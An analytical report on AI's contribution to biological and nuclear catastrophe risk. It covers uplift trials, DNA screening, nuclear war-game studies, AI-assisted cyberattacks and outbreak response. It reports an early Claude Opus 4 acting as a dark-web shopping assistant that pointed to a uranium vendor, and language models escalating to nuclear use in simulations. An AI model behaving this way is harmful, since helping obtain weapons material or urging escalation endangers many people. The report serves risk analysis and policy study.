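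Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), biologists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience does not protect against misuse, because the simplest forms need only basic skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. The Active Site trial partly supports their argument. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet for help. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three central tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided.

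SecureBio helped create the virology test and took part in both the computer trial and the reanalysis, so several of the more worrying findings come from one small community. They may still be right, but laboratory trials by other groups would strengthen the case.

The sceptics' argument about skill is weaker than it was in early 2025, because some of the apparent clumsiness turned out to be the result of bad advice, and newer models give better advice. The argument may weaken further if automated laboratories become common. Their argument about materials has barely been tested, because none of the laboratory trials asked novices to obtain materials themselves. AI may help little with that stage if suppliers check their customers and orders.

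### Lone novices, trained groups and states

How much AI adds to the risk of a biological catastrophe depends on who is using it. For a lone novice, the evidence shows a large gain in knowledge. The gain in laboratory skill was probably modest as of mid-2025 and may be larger now. There are many potential novices, but most will never attempt an attack, and each starts with such a small chance of success that even multiplying it many times may add little risk per person.

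Trained people start much closer to success. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were the work of a single government scientist. Someone like that already has the skill and often the materials, and AI could help with the parts of the work outside their specialty. An expert can also recognise a bad answer from an AI, which many of the Active Site novices could not.

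Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic and that one trained group has a 5% chance. If AI triples each novice's chance, the expected number of epidemics rises by 0.02. Raising the group's chance by a factor of only 1.4, to 7%, has the same effect. A small uplift for experts can therefore matter as much as a large one for novices, yet researchers have studied novices far more.

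The evidence on trained people comes mostly from planning exercises. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for PhD-level biologists and 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a later Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, but even their best plans were not fully workable. Governments would learn more from a comparable trial of experts in a real laboratory than from another test of novices. Such a trial would also show whether AI helps experts develop something new, which the worst irreversible harms, such as those feared from mirror bacteria, would require.

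Of the actors who might build biological weapons, states need AI least. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, many of whom did not know its real purpose, decades before chatbots existed. For a government with its own scientists and laboratories, AI mainly saves time and allows more designs, and fear of infecting its own population may restrain it more than any technical difficulty. Yet Anthropic's cases mostly involved state-supported or state-linked research, so the company has seen demand from this group. Account bans can slow such work, but a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no AI company can see what its scientists ask.

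## Whether AI makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely

Nine countries already hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so a nuclear war could begin with existing weapons, whereas someone who wants to start an epidemic first has to obtain a pathogen. AI could raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by helping someone build or obtain a weapon, by influencing a government's decision to use one, or by weakening deterrence, the fear of retaliation that discourages an attack.

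These routes call for different rules. California's SB 53 covers expert-level help with a nuclear weapon, so it applies to the first route. But no state law can control how the United States or China runs its missile forces, so closing the other two routes would require governments to accept limits on themselves.

### The claim about uranium

The California Report's one specific claim about AI and nuclear material is that Claude Opus 4 had demonstrated capabilities that included helping users "source nuclear-grade uranium". Bommasani and colleagues cited the system card, a document of test results that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025.

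The passage in the system card describes a test of whether the model would obey harmful instructions. Anthropic's researchers told an early version to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, a hidden part of the internet with many illegal markets, and not to question what the user wanted. They then asked it for weapons-grade nuclear material. The model found no direct listings, and the only uranium in the published transcript was ore. The model recommended a vendor of unspecified "Special Materials" who required encrypted messages, a minimum order of 5 kg and payment in cryptocurrency.

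The setting was simulated, so nobody obtained anything. A real buyer who followed such a lead might well have met a swindler or an undercover police officer. The test showed that the model would help, but not that its help would have brought anyone closer to a bomb.

Anthropic also fixed most of the problem before release. Its staff found they had accidentally left out the training data on harmful instructions of this kind. After they made several changes, the final model complied "very rarely", and usually only if the user also wrote the beginning of its answers. The sentence in the California Report does not mention that the behaviour came from an early version.

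The system card contains no measurement of nuclear uplift. Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The NNSA shares only high-level results with Anthropic, which does not publish them. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a detailed test could show a bomb-maker which problems matter. But outsiders cannot check these results the way they can check the published trials in biology.

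### Why nuclear material is harder to get than knowledge

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and weapons designers want about 90%. Reaching that level usually takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to process its spent fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's benchmark for a possible bomb is highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. In 2010, police in Georgia caught two men trying to sell 18 grams of highly enriched uranium, less than a thousandth of that amount. A small sample of uranium can't be grown into a larger one, as a sample of a virus might be.

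Knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon long ago. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within about three years. A modern AI model might shorten that work considerably, but it could not supply the uranium needed to build the bomb.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough nuclear material for a bomb and, if it does, a 20% chance of building one that works. The overall chance is 1 in 50,000. If AI raised the 20% to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 12,500. Governments could cancel that increase by guarding their stocks well enough to cut the chance of obtaining the material by three-quarters.

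Governments with their own uranium and engineers have more to gain from AI. Pakistan's weapons programme began with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. An AI model might help another country improve its centrifuges or hide its purchases. In 2025 Anthropic had a separate threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and judged Claude Opus 4 to be far below it. Models have improved a great deal since. But a country still needs years to build an enrichment plant, which gives other governments some chance of noticing.

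### Detecting questions about nuclear weapons

The NNSA's staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons questions from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as an email filter labels spam.

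The company and the agency tested the classifier on invented prompts, because the agency could not share secrets and the company wanted to protect its users' conversations. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were weapons queries, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so probably only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of classifying 80 of them without a mistake.

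When real threats are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If 1 in 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. Anthropic found false alarms when it began monitoring a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's staff, who did not know it was running.

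The classifier is a cheap early measure that seems to put little burden on honest users. But it covers only the knowledge stage, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can avoid it altogether.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what AI models might do if they advised or replaced national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models, now several generations old, play invented countries in a war game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

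In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed.

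At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% included a threat to attack the enemy's homeland with nuclear weapons. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of each model's games | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
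| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents introduced by the program turned a lesser nuclear action into a full attack. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. When games had a known final turn, it used them in every game and won 75%. A test without time pressure would have made the model look much safer than it was, and real leaders who receive a missile warning are under extreme time pressure.

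There are good reasons not to read these results as forecasts. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Some models were told that their opportunity might never come again, and every game had a winner, so a model that compromised risked losing. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. The sample was also small, at 21 games, and no humans played the same scenarios for comparison.

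People have mostly been more cautious than the models in war games. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American games from the Cold War and found that the players, many of them senior officials, were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that the models' behaviour is unusual, though the games were different.

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, got much milder results with another method. They gave eight models 76 short crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations. For each scenario, the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences about the danger to some versions, and asked every question five times.

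Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. The share recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. That share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't be the only reason their results differ. Part of the difference arises because a longer game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would have about a 28% chance of doing so at least once in a 16-turn game, the average length in Payne's tournament. GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games, so the competition, deadlines and accidents probably account for much of the rest.

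The answers were also unstable. A model's five attempts at the same question all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. The language a model reasons in can also matter. In the game used by *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two invented countries had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

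None of these experiments can measure how likely a war is, because that depends on what real officials do with the advice. But they give officials a good reason not to rely on a single answer from a language model, which may recommend a nuclear threat one time and talks the next, on the same facts.

### Less time to catch an error

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI is therefore more likely to influence a launch by shaping the warnings and advice that reach a leader than by giving the order.

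An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. Officers use part of that time to detect the launch, check the data and reach the head of government, who may then have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Some countries keep the option of launching their own missiles before the enemy's can arrive and destroy them. Under this policy, which strategists call launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war.

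On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles. A siren went off in a Soviet bunker, and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov (World Economic Forum, 2018). Petrov reported a malfunction because the computer showed only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve many more. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either.

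AI could help someone in Petrov's position. A better system might not confuse clouds with missiles, and earlier detection would leave more time to think. But false alarms would still outnumber real attacks if real attacks were rare enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given day, and that the warning system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm would then have about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to only about 9%.

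An officer who had heard that the new system was ten times as reliable might trust it far more than those numbers justify. The system might also combine the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, which saves time but could remove the separate check that Petrov used.

Automated advice can also shorten the time a leader takes to decide. If a computer lists retaliation options in seconds, the leader could use the time saved to check the warning, but may instead decide sooner for fear that the enemy is also moving faster. If confirming an attack with a second set of sensors takes eight minutes, a leader who orders a launch after five acts without that confirmation, and the missiles can't be recalled if the sensors then show that the warning was false.

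Some automation might reduce the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. Leaders who trust that retaliation will happen even if they are killed have less reason to launch before they are sure of an attack. But the system could also fail, and few people would be left to correct an error.

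### Finding the weapons that guarantee retaliation

Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Countries protect this ability mainly by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on trucks that move around. In 2018, the World Economic Forum summarised RAND's concern that AI might challenge the basic rules of deterrence and lead people into devastating decisions, even if no computer ever controlled a weapon.

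Trucks that carry missiles are hard to find because analysts cannot look at every satellite image in time. An AI system can check all the images quickly enough and combine them with radar and intercepted radio signals. A similar method might find submarines from the faint sounds and other traces they leave in the ocean.

An attacker would need to find nearly all of a country's nuclear forces. Suppose the country has 50 mobile launchers and an attack has the same independent probability of finding and destroying each one.

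| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

At 90%, the attacker should expect five missiles in return, which would be enough to deter most governments. Deterrence becomes much weaker as the figure rises from 90% to 99%. A country that believed its rival was approaching 99% might launch at the first sign of an attack, send its forces into the field early in a crisis or let local commanders fire without permission. Each of these steps makes an accidental war more likely. The country could take them even if it was wrong about its rival's technology, since its leaders would be acting on fear.

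The history of hunting mobile missiles supports the sceptics. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed success. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and in June 2025 Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in less than two weeks. But Israel controlled much of the sky over Iran, and a surprise attack that left half of a nuclear force intact would expose the attacker to devastating nuclear retaliation.

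Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater, modern submarines are very quiet, and they can hide in millions of square kilometres of ocean. AI can detect weak signals in noisy data, but only if they reach a sensor. Countries can also use AI to hide their submarines by planning routes or designing decoys. The danger is therefore greater for countries with few weapons and few submarines than for the United States or Russia.

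A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders could disable many nuclear weapons at once, without the attacker having to find each one. AI models that find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, have made this possibility more serious. The attack would still be extremely risky, because the attacker might lose several cities to retaliation if it failed. Command systems are often separate from the internet and have backups, and an attacker could not fully test the cyberweapon without revealing it.

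The more plausible danger may be a misunderstanding. A government that finds foreign software in its command network cannot easily tell whether a rival was spying or preparing to attack. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so interfering with one during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear war. If AI tools made such intrusions easier, there would be more of them, though defenders can use the same tools to find and repair security flaws first.

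### Nuclear war and human extinction

A nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people without wiping out humanity. In 2025, RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction and concluded that this was possible but extremely difficult. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers thought that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a greater threat.

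Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if AI somehow set off every warhead in the world, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions, fallout and resulting cold to kill everyone.

This finding matters for arguments that rely on the risk of extinction, such as Druzin and colleagues' argument for a legal duty, but it does little to weaken the case for preventing nuclear war. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a tenth of that number would be far more deaths than any war in history has caused.

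The RAND study is also about extinction, which is a separate question from how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war. AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no such war could kill everyone. Nobody has a good estimate of that increase. The biological evidence at least includes trials with a measured outcome, while the nuclear evidence consists mostly of simulations, old accidents and reasoning about how leaders might behave.

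### Agreements on human control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had said this together. The statement is a clear case of early governance, since neither country was known to have given AI that power. Neither wanted to, so both gave up almost nothing by agreeing.

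The statement also did not address most of the risk. A president who approves a strike in three minutes on a computer's advice is still in control in the narrow sense. The statement did not cover warning systems or the search for submarines, and it was not a treaty. Arms inspectors have been able to count missiles at a base, but they cannot easily see what software an officer consulted or how carefully the officer used it.

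In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Well over 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which have the most warheads, voted against it. A resolution on autonomous weapons in general attracted more support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that subject includes armed drones and is not specific to nuclear command.

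The United States and China went a little further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that they would also set up a channel for incidents.

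The channel may be more useful than a general promise. In Payne's games, a country that escalated by accident had no reliable way to convince its opponent that it hadn't meant to. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese military network without orders, as agents have broken into companies' systems, American officials would need a quick way to explain, though Chinese officials might not believe them.

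Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war. It may also be weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

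Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in his reported remarks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the understanding more useful by stating that it covers nuclear weapons and agreeing on a minimum check, such as confirmation from two independent sets of sensors before anyone treats a warning as real.

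## Whether there would be warning and the damage could be contained

Waiting for evidence does little harm if small incidents come first and people can contain the damage from a large one. Both conditions largely held for the AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026, but they would hold much less well for an epidemic. The case for acting early on biological risks therefore depends partly on how quickly health authorities could notice an outbreak and stop it.

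### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers running AI agents with software designed for testing defences, often on cheap open-weight models. The agents worked quickly and searched exhaustively, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents were also noisy enough to detect easily, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

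The biggest scare of the autumn concerned PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers noticed several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could see how to exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks on two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Calif reported the flaws to the foundation that maintains PHP, and the largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21 October (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

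PHP2Shell did not stay completely secret. The first attempted attacks came four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Leaks then forced the patches to be released early, and some operators shut their websites as a precaution (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*). On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

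By 26 October, one laboratory's decoy servers had received more than 50,000 attack requests. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had recorded 35 break-ins, but only on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack.

Real break-ins came to light three days later. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that one security company had counted six. Another company described a suspected Chinese campaign that had breached 24 firewalls from a list of 240 targets, including two that seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The break-ins were serious for the victims, but far short of the mass attack many experts had feared.

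Luck played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that most of the published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome doesn't settle that question, because the rush to patch was one of the reasons for it.

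Recovery may also become harder. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the British AI Security Institute had built, and the NCSC now wanted organisations to patch within hours.

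### Why an outbreak is harder to stop

Engineers can copy a software fix to every affected machine at almost no cost. When WordPress, a program for running websites, turned out to have a critical flaw in July 2026, its developers forced automatic updates on affected sites, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Speed mattered because attackers began using the flaw about 90 minutes after the patch appeared, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Nobody can update human immune systems this way. Researchers have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and then people have to agree to take it.

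Friendly researchers found a way to exploit the PHP flaws and gave defenders months to prepare. An attacker would be the first to know about an engineered pathogen, and doctors would learn about it only when sick patients came to them. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that experts widely expect attackers to use biological agents covertly, which makes timely detection central to any defence.

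A company hit by a cyberattack can disconnect its servers and restore them from backups. During an epidemic, people can stay at home, but they still need food and medical care, and deaths cannot be reversed.

Attackers generally have the advantage in both fields because they need only one weakness, while defenders have to guard against all of them. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* makes this comparison while discussing a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, who concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. The fields differ most in how fast defenders can repair a known weakness.

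### What each day of delay costs

If the number of cases doubles every three days, ten cases grow to 10 × 2^(t/3) after t days.

| Days since there were ten cases | Total cases if nothing slows the spread |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 320 |
| 30 | 10,240 |
| 45 | 327,680 |

A 15-day delay multiplies the number of cases by 32, whenever it occurs. The outbreak would have 320 cases if found on day 15 and about 10,000 if found on day 30. If officials then spent another 15 days arguing, the 10,000 cases would become more than 300,000.

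Delay can also rule out the cheapest response, which is to find each infected person and isolate their contacts. With this doubling time, about 21% of all cases so far are less than a day old. If tracing teams can handle 500 new cases a day, the outbreak exceeds their capacity at about 2,400 total cases, just before day 24. Hiring enough people to handle 1,000 a day would delay that point by only three days. After that, officials have to restrict everyone's movements or accept the epidemic.

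These figures depend heavily on how fast the disease spreads. If cases doubled every ten days, a 15-day delay would multiply them by only 2.8. Outbreaks also slow as people become immune or change their behaviour, so the formula describes only the early weeks, when containment is still possible.

### How long detection takes

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in the first half of December 2019. Doctors there raised the alarm at the end of the month, and the authorities closed the city on 23 January, about six weeks after the first known illness. Cases that double every three days increase about 16,000-fold in six weeks. Estimates of the actual early doubling time range from about two to seven days.

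An outbreak can go undetected for months. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a child in Guinea in December 2013, and health authorities did not identify the virus until March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people but did not become a pandemic, largely because Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids and patients are not infectious before they have symptoms. An airborne virus that spread unidentified for three months would be far harder to stop.

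Some public health experts have set targets of detecting an outbreak within seven days, notifying the authorities within one more day and starting an effective response within another seven. In a study of 41 past outbreaks and other health emergencies in five countries, about half were detected in time and about a quarter met all three targets. Detection within a week is therefore achievable, but governments can't rely on it.

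*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats COVID-19 as a stress test of US biological monitoring. It diagnoses failures in the existing systems and calls for monitoring that is always ready. It also has separate chapters on tracing an attack to its source and on the medical response. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026) is harsher, describing the American system as "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

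Deterrence by resilience is the idea that an attacker has less reason to start an outbreak if they expect the victims to contain it. RAND made a similar argument in August, when it proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks and described public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, reports that Steph Guerra, who led that work, also said AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

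This kind of deterrence should work best on governments, which want a military or political result and have a lot to lose. A cult that wants to kill as many people as possible may attack anyway, even if it expects a smaller epidemic, and nothing can deter an accident. Good detection would still reduce the harm in all of these cases, so preparedness is worth paying for even if it deters nobody.

### A vaccine in 100 days

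Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set a goal of cutting that time to 100 days for the next pandemic. The G7 countries endorsed the goal.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would be too slow on its own. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, ten cases would exceed the world's population in 89 days, so other measures would have to slow the disease first. If officials discovered the outbreak on day 30, with about 10,000 cases, and distancing and tracing stretched the doubling time to 15 days, there would be about a million cases after another 100 days. If they discovered it on day 45 instead, there would be about 33 million. If the vaccine took 326 days, the same calculation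 would give more cases than there are people for either discovery date.

A modelling team led by Gregory Barnsley estimated in 2024 that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days would have prevented more than eight million deaths. Faster vaccines could therefore save millions of lives even without containing the outbreak. But a vaccine for an unfamiliar engineered pathogen might take longer to develop, because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years before 2020. Participants at the CGSR workshop noted that AI could shorten the work. Even after a vaccine is authorised, factories need time to make enough doses and clinics need time to give them.

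### What screening DNA orders can stop

Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker before anyone falls ill. Sellers check whether an order matches part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In the United States, this screening was voluntary until recently.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after its deadline. Scientists with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in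 October 2027.

The main gap in the US policy on synthetic DNA is that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can avoid the cost of screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, describes further limits that other experts pointed out. The policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and a later president could revise it. It is also unclear whether the standards institute will have enough money for its new duties.

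Only Congress can extend the rules to every American supplier. The Senate bill whose delay Panjabi noted, S. 3741, and its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had not passed by mid-November. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress.

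Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening rules to keep access to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own policies.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would have about a 72% chance of failing. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from one of them, so Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Screening would not stop someone who already had a pathogen, as the government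 scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters did.

### How much time a closed model's safeguards buy

A company can block dangerous questions on its own service, but this protection weakens when someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities, because users can retrain that model to remove its safeguards. One company's filters can therefore restrict access to a particular ability only until an open-weight model matches it.

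Researchers measure the delay by comparing when closed and open models reach the same score on a test. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the average at about three months. There is no agreed figure for late 2026, but Kapoor and Narayanan describe the gap as a matter of months. The attackers that autumn evidently found open models good enough to use. Those who breached the 24 firewalls had used the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Kimi and had also installed Anthropic's Claude Code.

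The gap between open-weight and closed models may be different in biology than on general tests. CFG notes that by July 2025, DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 was ahead of the more heavily protected Claude Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so they cannot show whether R1 was equally dangerous.

In September 2026, Anthropic found that its best model could help with known weapons. If open models are three months behind in this respect, one would reach that level in December 2026, and if they are 22 months behind, in July 2028. The new DNA screening policy, the main American barrier at the DNA supplier, takes full effect in October 2027. Unless open models are more than 13 months behind, one with this ability will be available before then.

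Developers can make open models somewhat safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology and lost little general ability. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in a question, and other developers do not have to filter their data.

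Governments could use those months to finish the screening rules or build up vaccine production. If they do neither, a closed model's safeguards will mostly have postponed the same risk.

### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

Waiting for a limited AI disaster to shock governments into acting could fail even if such disasters are much more likely than catastrophes. Suppose they are nine times as likely in any year, so that the chance of a limited disaster coming first is 90%. If governments respond with effective rules half the time, the chance that the first disaster leads to effective rules before a catastrophe is 45%, and it is lower if a catastrophe could come while governments are still writing them. A second limited disaster might prompt effective rules if the first did not, but waiting for it would mean running the risk for longer.

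The same release of a contagious pathogen might infect a dozen people or start a pandemic, depending partly on chance, such as whom the first patients meet. An outbreak that died out could serve as a warning only if somebody recognised it as deliberate. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers, and learned that the poisoning was deliberate about a year later, after the group's leader accused some of his followers.

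The influenza outbreak of 1977 is an even worse precedent. An H1N1 virus that had disappeared about 20 years earlier turned up in China and the Soviet Union, spread around the world and killed an estimated 700,000 people. Influenza viruses change constantly, but virologists reported in 1978 that this one was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. It had probably been stored in a freezer and released through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. Nobody has established which, and the outbreak led to no major reform of laboratory safety. Descendants of the virus kept circulating until 2009.

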